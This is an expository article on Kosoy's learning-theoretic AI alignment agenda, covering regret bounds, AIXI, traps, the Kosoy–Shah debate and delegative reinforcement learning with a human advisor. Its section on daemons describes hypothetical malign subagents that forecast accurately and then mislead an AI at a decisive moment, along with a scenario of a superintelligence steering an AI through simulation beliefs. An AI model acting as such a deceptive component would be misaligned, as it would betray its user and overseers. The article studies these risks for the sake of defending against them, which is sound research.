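# The Learning-Theoretic Alignment Agenda, 2018 to 2025

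## Treating an AI system as a learner: the ideas the agenda starts from

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Vanessa Kosoy published its first outline in 2018. The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents using learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with proving how well and how fast algorithms can learn from data. Kosoy hopes that researchers could use such a theory to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least reduce the question to whether the proof's assumptions hold in practice. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she compares this to cryptography and accepts that it has the same limit, since a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday.

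### Policies, hypotheses and regret

The agenda takes most of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has seen and done so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The environment is also a rule, which maps the history and the latest action to probabilities for what comes next. The standard model of an environment is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. An MDP has a set of states, and the current state contains all the information that bears on the next reward and state. A backgammon position is such a state, because how the pieces got there doesn't affect what can happen next.

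At the start, the agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a set of hypotheses, each a possible description of the environment. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in. As observations arrive, hypotheses that predicted them well gain probability and the rest lose it.

Learning theorists grade such an agent by its regret. Write μ for the true hypothesis, π for the learner's policy and T for the number of steps:

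Regret(π, μ, T) = Best(μ, T) − Earned(π, μ, T)

Best is the highest expected total reward that any policy could collect in μ over T steps, including a policy written by someone who already knew μ. Earned is the expected total that the learner actually collects. Regret is therefore the expected reward the learner loses by not knowing μ at the start. Every learner has some regret, because it has to try actions to find out what they do.

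What matters is how regret grows with T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can be as large as T, and a learner whose regret stays proportional to T never catches up. Sublinear regret means that regret divided by T shrinks to zero. Suppose regret grows like the square root of T. After 10,000 steps the learner is 100 points behind, or 1% per step; after a million steps it is 1,000 points behind, or 0.1% per step. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays under some such curve, and a set of hypotheses is learnable if a single policy achieves sublinear regret whichever of them is true. (Kosoy often replaces the horizon T with a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, and studies what happens as γ approaches 1. The idea is the same.)

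Kosoy considers an agent to have learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so a regret bound describes which facts an agent can learn and how quickly. This matters to her because, if an alignment scheme requires an AI to learn what its user values, somebody has to check that it can do so in a practical amount of time.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

LTA begins from AIXI, a model Hutter (2000) introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI combines decision theory, which explains how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies the probabilities when they are not.

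AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that take in the agent's actions and output observations and rewards. The prior is a version of Occam's razor in which a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1024 of the weight. Updating is Bayesian. In the simplest version, which Hutter describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI discards every program that contradicts the history so far. It then maximizes expected utility by averaging future reward over the remaining programs, finding the policy with the highest average, and taking that policy's next action.

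No computer can run AIXI. Weighing the programs requires knowing what each would output, but some run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can identify those programs in general. Hutter calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm because it is only "limit-computable," meaning that a machine could print guesses that eventually settle on the right action but could never confirm that they had settled. He also constructed a version with limits on time and program length, but its computation time is still exponential.

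AIXI has a less obvious weakness that would remain even with unlimited computing power: it is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but AIXI need not get the highest reward in any individual environment. Jan Leike and Hutter showed how bad this can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Suppose the prior puts heavy weight on the claim that any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the fixed policy earns a tolerable amount, AIXI sticks to it and never takes the single exploratory action that would refute the claim.

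Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would eventually behave optimally, in a weak sense, in every computable environment turned out to be false. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved a broader result in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), that no computable agent meets this standard in all deterministic computable environments. So AIXI's failure is partly a sign that the standard is too strict.

### Traps

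A trap is an irreversible transition after which the agent can no longer get good reward. Two simple worlds show how traps affect regret bounds. In world 1, action A leads to reward 0 forever and action B leads to reward 1 forever. In world 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent chooses once, with no information about which world it is in.

Suppose the learner chooses A with probability p and then collects rewards for T steps. The best policy earns T in either world. In world 1 the learner expects to earn (1 − p)T, so its regret is pT. In world 2 its regret is (1 − p)T. The two regrets add up to T whatever p is, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. No learning algorithm can avoid this linear growth, because the learner has no information before the choice and can't change it afterward. If the learner could choose again at every step, there would be no trap. It could try A once and switch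 if the reward was 0, and its regret would be at most 1 however long it ran.

A Bayesian agent that gives world 1 a probability of 70% will choose B, which is sensible, but in world 2 it will lose everything. The set of all computable environments contains pairs like this, so AIXI satisfies no regret bound over that set. I don't think anyone should blame the agent for this, and Kosoy instead faults how learning theorists define their guarantees.

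Most of the field has worked around the problem, usually in one of two ways that Kosoy describes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Some theorists assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide learning into episodes, with a fresh start after each, so that the learner can make many fatal mistakes in training and keep learning. Both assumptions are reasonable for a program learning a video game, but much less so for a powerful AI acting in the real world, where, to use Kosoy's example, jumping off a cliff is often irreversible.

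Algorithms designed for trap-free worlds are also unsafe in worlds with traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that agents built for sublinear regret in trap-free worlds fall into traps when traps exist, because their guarantees depend on trying everything. Requiring only that an agent behave optimally in the long run makes the problem worse. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that once an agent is in a trap, all policies are equally good, so the agent counts as optimal from then on.

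A natural fallback is to drop the regret requirement and ask only that the agent do well on average under its prior. But according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, once traps are allowed, even approximating the policy that does best on average is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even for a small number of simple deterministic hypotheses.

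### When the true world is not on the list

So far we have assumed that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses, an assumption that learning theorists call realizability. It is almost certainly false for an agent in the real world.

The first reason is that the real world is too large for the learner to model exactly. A learner has to do some computation with each hypothesis it uses to predict or plan, so it needs more computing power than any single hypothesis describes. It can therefore hold only hypotheses about worlds simpler than itself. But an exact model of the real world would have to include the learner's own computation as well as everything around it.

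The second reason is other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Game theorists call this the "grain of truth" problem, and unlimited computing power does not remove it. AIXI considers only computable environments, and a world containing a second AIXI is not computable. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. When any definite answer would create a paradox, the oracle answers at random. Kosoy objects that many different reflective oracles exist and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, which would require someone to coordinate their designs in advance.

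When a problem is nonrealizable, meaning that none of the learner's hypotheses is true, a regret bound proved for those hypotheses gives no guarantee in the learner's actual environment. For plain prediction, theorists handle this by comparing the learner with its best hypothesis. This theory is well developed for prediction but much less so for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions change what it sees.

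### MIRI's agenda and Kosoy's first papers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose address appears on Kosoy's papers of 2016 and 2017, had already made several of these difficulties central to its research. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) objected that Solomonoff and Hutter keep the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a channel for observations and actions. Kosoy later called the agent's privileged position in this setup Cartesian privilege. Soares and Fallenstein asked what induction should look like for an agent that is part of the world it studies and runs on that world's hardware. They also listed the problems of decision theory, reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, and logical uncertainty (how to reason well about mathematical facts that one lacks the time to work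 out). Their model was Claude Shannon's account of chess as a search through a tree of moves. The full tree is far too big to build, but the idea of it is needed to explain why a practical chess program works.

In May 2016 MIRI announced that half of its team would move to a second agenda, focused on systems resembling present-day machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out the agenda's eight research areas, which concern specifying the right objective and avoiding harmful side effects when the objective is wrong. Kosoy's two papers from this period belong with the older line of work, though she drew more on complexity theory and statistical learning than on formal logic.

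The earlier paper, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), is about logical uncertainty. In its opening example, a car drives past with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers of that size are prime, and you can see that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That raises the chance to about 22%, so you should take the bet. Classical probability theory can't account for the 22%, because the number plate already contains all the information needed to settle the question (the number is 271 × 28,099, so it is not prime). Kosoy instead defines an estimator as optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time algorithm has a mean squared error that is lower by more than a negligible amount. She proved that such estimators behave much as probabilities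 should. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, they add up correctly over mutually exclusive events, and they have a counterpart of conditional probability. The weak point is that, as Kosoy also showed, some problems have no optimal estimator unless the algorithm may use precomputed advice. With a short string of advice for each problem size, a version of these estimators exists for every problem, but the advice may be uncomputable.

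The second paper, Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), addresses nonrealizability. It starts from the idea that a world too complicated to model may still have simple features, which a forecaster should at least learn. Her example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others follow no computable pattern. An ordinary hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the unpredictable bits as well, so every computable hypothesis is wrong. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary version of Solomonoff's method can fail to learn even this pattern, although a normalized version succeeds.

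Kosoy's solution was to allow hypotheses that describe only some features of the data. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions. In the example, it is the set of all distributions under which the second bit of each pair copies the first. She proved that for any countable collection of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that is true of the sequence. This holds even if an adversary picks the unpredictable part after seeing the forecasts.

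The proof treats the forecast as prices in a betting market, an idea Kosoy took from MIRI's work on "logical inductors". Each incomplete model gets gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the prices conflict with it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the gamblers as a group make no profit, which caps what any one of them can win. If a model were true and the prices kept conflicting with it, its gamblers would exceed that cap, so the prices must eventually become consistent with the model.

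The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy deliberately left aside how much computation is needed. The theorem also covers only forecasting. The forecaster takes no actions and earns no reward, so the paper contains no policy and no regret bound. In 2020 infra-Bayesianism extended the same idea to agents that act, starting from closed convex sets of distributions, known as credal sets.

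## The 2018 research outline

Kosoy set out her programme in *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, a 2018 essay posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. The essay is a plan and proves no new theorems. Kosoy first argues for her approach, then lists the problems to solve: the foundations of the theory, protocols for learning what an AI's user values, malign subagents inside an AI (which she calls "daemons"), and self-improving AI.

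### The argument for a general theory

Kosoy treats alignment theory as part of a general theory of intelligence. She later told Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the danger from AI became real to her once she could express it mathematically, with values as a utility function and an agent as something that optimizes it. Nothing in that mathematics makes a capable optimizer care about people. Informally, she defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it belongs to, and uses them to make long-term plans. The definition deliberately covers humans as well as machines, because if an AI has to learn a person's values, a theory of how it does so needs a mathematical description of the person too.

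Her next step is to begin with the properties an agent should have and look for algorithms afterward. Sorting shows why the order matters. A programmer can define a sorted list without knowing how to sort one, then use the definition to check whether a sorting method works. Nobody had a comparable definition of an aligned AI in 2018. In deep learning, the training of large neural networks, engineers by contrast first found by trial and error which designs worked, and theorists are still trying to explain why.

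Kosoy wants the definitions stated in the language of learning theory because she thinks learning captures most of what people mean by thinking. She wants to judge proposed solutions by what someone can prove about them. A program that does nothing is harmless, as she pointed out to Petillo, but it doesn't help against a dangerous AI that somebody else builds. Such a program would pass a test that required only a proof of harmlessness, but it wouldn't satisfy a regret bound, because it gets much less reward than the best policy could. If the reward in the regret formula measures what the user actually values, low regret means that the AI is both safe and useful. An alignment scheme then becomes a way of learning values that provably achieves a regret bound.

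### Why proofs, and what they leave in doubt

In 2018, Kosoy argued for rigor partly because humanity may get only one attempt. If the first sufficiently powerful AI is misaligned, nobody may be around to correct the design. She also argued that the stakes are so high that researchers should aim for as much reliability as time allows.

In a later debate with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had reviewed her essay when it came out, she also argued that researchers need theory to know what experiments on weak AI systems imply about strong ones. She compared them to engineers who test a spacecraft's parts on Earth and need theory to know what the results imply about Mars. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* had made a related argument, that designing an aligned system takes theory beyond what a misaligned one requires.

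In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, gave another reason for mathematical precision. Confidence of 99.99%, which is ordinarily plenty, can be too low when an AI searches through many plans. Suppose 99.99% of the plans open to an AI are safe, and it searches a million of them for the one that scores highest on its objective. About 100 of the million are unsafe, and if unsafe plans tend to score well, the search will pick one. Garrabrant's own example was a million draws from a bell curve, the largest of which is almost certain to lie at least four standard deviations above the mean. Shah accepted this argument for a superintelligence, though he thought humans were fairly good at keeping one another in check.

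Kosoy's comparison with cryptography helps show what doubt remains after a proof. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme comes with a proof that anyone who can decrypt arbitrary messages without the key can also factor large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but the proof replaces a vague worry that someone clever might break the scheme with a precise question that mathematicians have worked on for centuries. A proof that an AI is aligned would likewise leave open whether the AI, its user and the world meet the proof's assumptions.

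### Foundations

The foundational problem is to define an ideal agent that is as general as AIXI but lacks its defects. A solution would need a regret bound over a very broad set of hypotheses. The bound would have to hold even when environments contain traps or are nonrealizable, and it would have to apply to an algorithm that a computer can run.

By 2018, Leike and colleagues had partial results for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Unlike AIXI, such an agent keeps exploring, because it occasionally draws a hypothesis it considers unlikely. They proved that the value of its policy converges to that of the best policy, and that it achieves sublinear regret if the environment always lets it recover from mistakes, a condition that excludes traps.

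Leike also ruled out Pareto optimality as a definition of a good agent, a seemingly natural choice. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He proved that when the environments are all the computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that acts at random, so the definition can't be used to choose between policies. He also corrected Hutter's claim that AIXI is limit-computable. It is not, although some limit-computable agents come arbitrarily close to it.

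Theorists knew less about learning under realistic limits on computing power. Kosoy considers the theory essentially complete for support vector machines, an older method of classifying data. Neural networks are much harder to analyse. Theorists can show that training one network to reproduce another is infeasible in some situations, yet networks learn many real tasks. Kosoy infers that real problems share some property that makes them learnable. Describing that property would amount to finding the right set of hypotheses for an agent in the real world. She told Petillo that theorists had managed this only for very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers.

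### Value learning protocols

AIXI receives its reward as a number from outside, and nobody knows how to express human values as such a number, so the AI has to learn them from the user. A value learning protocol specifies how the user and the AI communicate, for example through demonstrations or answers to questions, and what the AI may assume about the user. The regret formula stays the same, except that the rewards now come from the user's utility function, which the AI doesn't know at the start. A hypothesis therefore has to describe the user's values as well as the environment.

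This creates a difficulty even in a world without traps. Suppose two hypotheses about the user predict the same behaviour whatever the AI does. Under hypothesis 1, the user gains 1 point of value whenever the AI takes action A and nothing when it takes action B. Under hypothesis 2, the values are reversed. If the AI chooses A in a fraction f of its T steps, its regret is (1 − f)T under hypothesis 1 and fT under hypothesis 2. As with a trap, the two regrets add up to T, so at least one grows linearly, but here the AI can switch actions at any step and still never learn which is right. A protocol with a regret bound must therefore guarantee that the user's words and actions will eventually distinguish any two hypotheses on which the AI ought to act differently.

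Behaviour alone can't guarantee that an AI learns what a person values. If a father loses a chess game to his daughter, his moves are consistent with wanting to win and playing badly, or with wanting to lose and playing very well. To tell which, the AI needs an assumption about how competently people pursue their goals. Perfect rationality is the simplest assumption, but it would lead the AI to conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit just likes cigarettes. Kosoy hoped that work on value learning would help answer the philosophical question of what imperfect rationality is, because a definition would have to be good enough to support a regret bound.

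The best-known existing method was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Kosoy objected that it may infer an entirely wrong reward function if its assumptions about human behaviour are wrong. Her own line of work, begun in 2017, let the AI delegate actions to the user.

### Daemons

A daemon is a part of an AI system that pursues goals of its own. One might arise in AIXI without anybody designing it, because AIXI's hypotheses include every computer program, and some programs simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. If those inhabitants worked out that an AI was using their world to make predictions, they could predict accurately for years and then give a false forecast when it would change what the AI did. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's prior might be vulnerable to this.

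Bayesian updating does not protect against a daemon before it makes its false forecast. If the daemon's hypothesis and the true one have assigned the same probability to every observation so far, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as it was in the prior, so a daemon that starts out twice as probable as the true hypothesis is still twice as probable after a billion observations.

For pure prediction, this does limited damage. If every hypothesis makes definite forecasts and the AI follows their weighted majority, each mistake refutes hypotheses that held at least half of the remaining weight. The AI can therefore make at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the true hypothesis's initial weight. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 100 mistakes, which hardly matter over a million forecasts. But a single wrong forecast may be enough to lead an acting agent into a trap. A guarantee against daemons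 has to hold at every step, so the daemon problem is closely connected to proving regret bounds when traps exist.

Kosoy later used a version of this problem to argue that good intentions aren't enough. In her example, a malicious superintelligence called Beta leads an AI to believe that it is probably in a simulation Beta controls. The AI still means to serve its user, but its mistaken belief gives Beta a way to influence our world. Shah thought this was unlikely to be the main danger. He replied that the first advanced AIs might not think about simulations, or that nobody might be able to construct a convincing enough hypothesis of this kind. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the damage would be enormous and the solution may take a long time to find.

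### Recursive self-improvement

An AI that can do research may be able to redesign itself, and the new version may do the same. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate self-improvement with an agent named Emmy, who is part of the environment she acts on. Emmy can therefore try to improve her own machinery, but she needs some way to be sure that her changes are for the better. She has to judge them with her current mind, although they are meant to produce a better one.

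A solution would have to guarantee that the AI's goals survive the whole series of changes. If each redesign has an independent 1% chance of damaging the AI's goals, they survive 100 redesigns with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A damaged goal may also be a trap, because the new version has no reason to restore the old one.

MIRI had approached the problem through formal logic and run into Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If an agent adopts a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is trustworthy, and the successor uses the same formal system, the agent has to prove that its own system can be trusted, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Learning theory does not require such a proof, because a learner can have good statistical grounds for believing that a procedure works without being able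 to derive this from axioms. In 2018, though, this was only a research direction, and Kosoy had no regret bound for a self-improving agent.

Shah doubted that the problem needed proofs. Responding that year to another writer's argument for proving each self-modification safe, he said that a bad change would more likely make a system worse at its job than give it dangerous goals, and that a system that had only become worse at its job would probably still be competent enough to notice the change and undo it. His example was OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota, one version of which learned to beat humans despite a serious bug. This is decent evidence that learning systems tolerate some errors. But OpenAI could watch the score and restart a game, whereas an AI whose goals had changed might keep performing just as well until the change mattered.

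### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

Shah's main objection in the later debate was that theorists would end up proving the safety of something other than the real system. He imagined an engineer who proves that a bridge will stand, assuming that the forces on it never exceed some limit. The bridge then collapses because of resonance, which the engineer hadn't considered. In an environment with many complicated interactions, he argued, a theorist can either prove nothing or prove something from assumptions that don't hold. He added that theory succeeds in physics because physicists aim to describe what they observe, and don't need assumptions about a large and messy system.

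Kosoy replied that resonance is a reason to use theory, because it follows from the equations for the simplest oscillating object. A weight on a frictionless spring shows what she means. Let r be the frequency of a repeated push divided by the spring's natural frequency. The push produces a steady swing that is larger than the displacement from a constant push of the same strength by a factor of

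1 / |1 − r²|

At r = 0.99 the factor is about 50, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1, so no limit on force can guarantee a limit on movement. An engineer who tried to prove the bridge safe from the force limit alone would find that the proof fails without an assumption about frequencies, even if they had never heard of resonance. Kosoy concluded that a theorist needs reasonable assumptions but not a list of everything that might go wrong.

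Kosoy's reply answers Shah if the engineer uses a model in which bridges can swing. If the model treats the bridge as rigid, the engineer's proof would be valid but the bridge would still collapse. Engineers can get the right model from physics, but for an AI that acts among people, choosing the model is a large part of the remaining work, and Kosoy's reply doesn't show that anyone can do it.

She also replied that assumptions only have to be close enough to the truth. Engineers constantly use algorithms whose assumptions are false, such as the Kalman filter, which estimates the position of a moving object from noisy measurements. When the extra work is worthwhile, they calculate how much a given violation would change the result and check that the actual violation is small enough. She distinguished this kind of analysis from formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof about a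 program's code. Verification can show that the code implements an algorithm correctly, but people still need a theory to know that the algorithm is safe.

Shah also thought that insisting on mathematics would rule out the most believable assumptions. "A human who thinks for a day is safe" seems plausible, but it is hard to express in a theory whose basic objects are the weights of a neural network. Kosoy thought it could be done, starting with a theorem that a certain network can learn any function in some set F. If F contains the function from what a person sees to what they decide after a day's thought, and those decisions never lose much long-term value, then a network that learns to imitate that person is provably safe. Shah expected to find some step in such an argument implausible, most likely the claim that F contains the function describing the person's thought.

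Their disagreement then came down to a question that research could settle. Shah guessed that any general theorem about what neural networks can learn would either require far too much data or depend on a condition that most real tasks violate. For instance, if a learner needs one example for every combination of inputs and each input has 10 possible values, 3 inputs require 1,000 examples and 100 inputs require 10¹⁰⁰. Kosoy agreed that such a theorem would be worthless, but she expected better ones. Fairly simple learning algorithms, with few changes, work on images, speech, language, games and protein folding. She argued that it would be strange if these subjects shared some very complicated property that the algorithms happened to encode. The success of deep learning supports her belief that a simple assumption exists, but it doesn't show that theorists will find it.

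Shah said he would change his mind if given a mathematical definition of safety that didn't just move the difficulty elsewhere, or equivalently a program that could examine an AI system and report whether it was safe. He would accept a program that needed unlimited computing power and sometimes rejected safe systems. When Kosoy asked whether a regret bound under otherwise realistic assumptions would count, Shah said it probably would.

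### Objections about time and priorities

In his 2018 review, Shah agreed that the stakes justified high reliability. But he thought it unlikely that humanity would get only one attempt, and he thought Kosoy's level of rigor would take much longer than the time available. He said these disagreements made it hard for him to evaluate the agenda itself.

Shah later illustrated his view with a choice between two machines. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each flip with probability 1%. Machine B is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Machine A gives the right answer about 97% of the time, because its errors matter only when the result is close. If you try to build machine B and guess when you fail to finish, you have a 75% chance of being right. Shah didn't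 mean the numbers as a model of AI risk. The example also assumes that machine A's errors are rare and random, and Garrabrant argued against expecting this when a powerful optimizer is searching for exceptions.

For Shah, machine A stood for work on alignment as Christiano had defined it earlier in 2018, meaning getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. Such an AI can still misunderstand the operator or make mistakes. Shah thought this kind of alignment covered a large share of the ways AI could go wrong and was easier to achieve than Kosoy's goal. Kosoy considered the definition both too vague and too weak. She asked whether an AI that infers completely wrong values through inverse reinforcement learning is trying to help but mistaken about what the user wants, or is pursuing something else. She objected that the answer depends on how an observer interprets the algorithm, but the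 AI's safety does not. Shah conceded that some cases were ambiguous but thought most would be clear to someone who knew all the facts.

Kosoy accepted that a shortage of time may force people to combine unrealistic models with experiments and informal reasoning. She saw no reason to settle for that so early, and proposed working toward realistic theory while preparing fallbacks, since even an unfinished theory would probably yield useful insights. When Petillo interviewed her, she still thought that AI capable of threatening humanity's existence was probably decades away. She said that if governments managed to delay dangerous AI, they would only gain time, and that theory was the most important use of that time. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that she mostly stood by the philosophy of the 2018 essay.

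## Delegative reinforcement learning, 2017–2019

When Kosoy published the 2018 outline, she already had a first theorem about an AI working with a person. It gives a regret bound, in worlds that contain traps, for *delegative reinforcement learning* (DRL), in which an agent can hand any decision to an advisor. She developed the idea in posts from 2017 onward and wrote up the core of it in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* for a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) describes the aim as understanding systems that learn with a human in the loop and have formal guarantees, including of safety.

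An agent can't avoid linear regret unless it has some information about which action is fatal. Kosoy starts from the premise that people already have this information for any job they can do, such as surgery. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as mathematics, so she has the agent learn it by watching them. In 1997, Clouse had studied agents that could "ask for help", but as far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved a regret bound for one.

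### The advisor

On each round, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor picks an action, which has the same effect on the world as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the state of the world.

The theorem requires the advisor to be "ε-sane," which means that two things hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward available in the long run.
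- With probability greater than ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent.

The agent violates the first condition by entering a trap, but not by wasting ten rounds, because ten rounds are a vanishing share of a long enough future.

A sane advisor can still perform badly. If there are ten actions and none is fatal, an advisor who picks among them at random is sane for any ε below 1/10. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have regret proportional to T, so the agent has to end up performing better than its advisor.

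Each of the agent's hypotheses describes how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves in each state. Modeling the advisor lets the agent learn which actions are safe by watching. Since a sane advisor never takes a fatal action, any action the advisor sometimes takes must be safe.

### The algorithm

The agent uses posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) with an added rule for when to delegate. The designer chooses an interval length L and a probability threshold η in advance.

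1. Give each of the N hypotheses the same probability.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities. For the next L rounds, plan to follow a policy that would be optimal if it were true.
3. Before each action, check it against every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor would sometimes take this action under all of them, take it. If the advisor would never take it under even one of them, delegate.
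4. Update the probabilities on the new state and, after delegating, on the advisor's action.
5. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η. If this removes the hypothesis drawn in step 2, spend the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check, and delegate when none does.
6. After L rounds, go back to step 2.

Step 5 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent delegating. With it, the agent may discard the true hypothesis and then enter a trap, but Kosoy shows that the probability of discarding it is at most η(N − 1).

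### An example with two worlds

Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C. In world 1, A earns 1 point per round, C earns half a point, and B is a trap that earns 0 forever. In world 2, A and B trade places. The advisor knows which world this is, and takes the good action (A in world 1, B in world 2) 20% of the time and C the other 80%.

If world 1 is the real one and the agent draws it, the agent plans to take A. But A is fatal in world 2, where a sane advisor would never take it, so A fails the check and the agent delegates. (If the agent had drawn world 2, it would have planned to take B, which fails for the same reason.) When the advisor takes C, which is equally likely in both worlds, the probabilities stay at 50% and the agent delegates again. Eventually the advisor takes A, which has probability zero in world 2, so the agent rules out world 2 and takes A itself from then on.

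On average this takes five delegations, four of which earn half a point instead of a whole one, so the expected regret is 2 points however long the agent runs. The advisor acting alone would lose 0.4 points per round, and an agent with no advisor would have a regret of at least T/2 in one of the two worlds.

### The regret bound

Kosoy states the bound in terms of the discount factor γ. Here T stands for 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many rounds ahead the agent cares about. For every one of the N hypotheses, if it is true and T is large enough,

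Regret per round < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4) · T^(−1/4)

A is the number of actions, C is a constant, and τ measures how much a non-fatal mistake can reduce total reward.

The proof adds up four costs. Up to constants, they are:

- ηN, for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis
- τ/L, for switching plans between intervals
- the square root of L ln N / (ηT), for following plans drawn from wrong hypotheses
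- L ln N (1/ε + A) / (η²T), for delegating

A smaller η reduces the first term and a longer interval L reduces the second, but both changes raise the last two. If η shrinks like T^(−1/4) and L grows like T^(1/4), all four terms shrink like T^(−1/4), which gives the bound.

The loss from delegating stays limited because the agent learns something, on average, each time it delegates. It delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor is informative. Kosoy proves that each delegation yields at least about ηε of information in expectation. The agent starts with only ln N of uncertainty, so it should delegate at most about ln N / (ηε) times. With η chosen as above, this bound grows like the fourth root of T.

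Total regret therefore grows like T^(3/4), which is sublinear, but the average loss per round falls slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 10% at a horizon of 10,000 and reaches 1% only at a horizon of 100 million. The dependence on N is worse, because the factor N⁶ means that doubling the number of hypotheses requires a horizon at least 64 times longer for the same guarantee. An agent in the real world would need an enormous number of hypotheses, so the theorem shows that learning in the presence of traps is possible but doesn't offer a practical way to do it.

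The paper lists other limits. It covers only Markov decision processes with finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The algorithm is also not "anytime," meaning that the designer has to set η and L in advance for a particular discount factor, and the guarantee applies only to that one. An earlier version, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, October 2017), extends to a countably infinite set of hypotheses, but the extension guarantees only that the agent eventually learns, not how fast.

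Michael Cohen, commenting on that post, wondered whether the result covered only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, which would rule out traps. He had noticed that a proof assumes that every state is reachable. But the proof only needs states to be reachable from the starting point, which allows for traps that the agent can enter but not leave.

### Learning values from the advisor

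In the work described so far, the agent can see its reward. Kosoy had begun with a harder problem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which presents a value learning protocol in which only the advisor knows the reward and the agent has to infer it from the advisor's actions.

Since the agent must now learn values from the advisor's behaviour, the advisor must satisfy a stronger condition. A "soft maximizer," for example, satisfies it by taking each action with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's long-run value as a share of the most that anyone could earn. A larger β makes the advisor favour better actions more strongly. Two hypotheses about the advisor's values that imply different best actions also predict different behaviour, so the agent can distinguish them by watching the advisor for long enough.

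Kosoy's theorem requires β to grow faster than T^(2/3), because the losses from the agent's own choices and from delegation both vanish in the long run only if it does. The agent delegates when every available action has an expected loss above 1/(βT^(1/3)), so the total loss from its own choices over T rounds is at most about T^(2/3)/β. It delegates about T^(2/3) times, losing about 1/β each time, which comes to the same total.

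The theorem holds even if the advisor only slightly favors good actions over useless ones, provided that it almost never takes a disastrous one. Kosoy gave an example in which one action is a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1 point. At a horizon of 1,000 rounds, the borderline value of β is 100. The advisor then takes the good action only about 10% more often than the useless one, and acting alone it would earn only slightly more than half of the available reward. The agent needs on the order of 100 observations to notice a difference that small, and after that it takes the good action every time. The advisor's probability of stepping into the trap is around 10⁻⁴⁴ per round.

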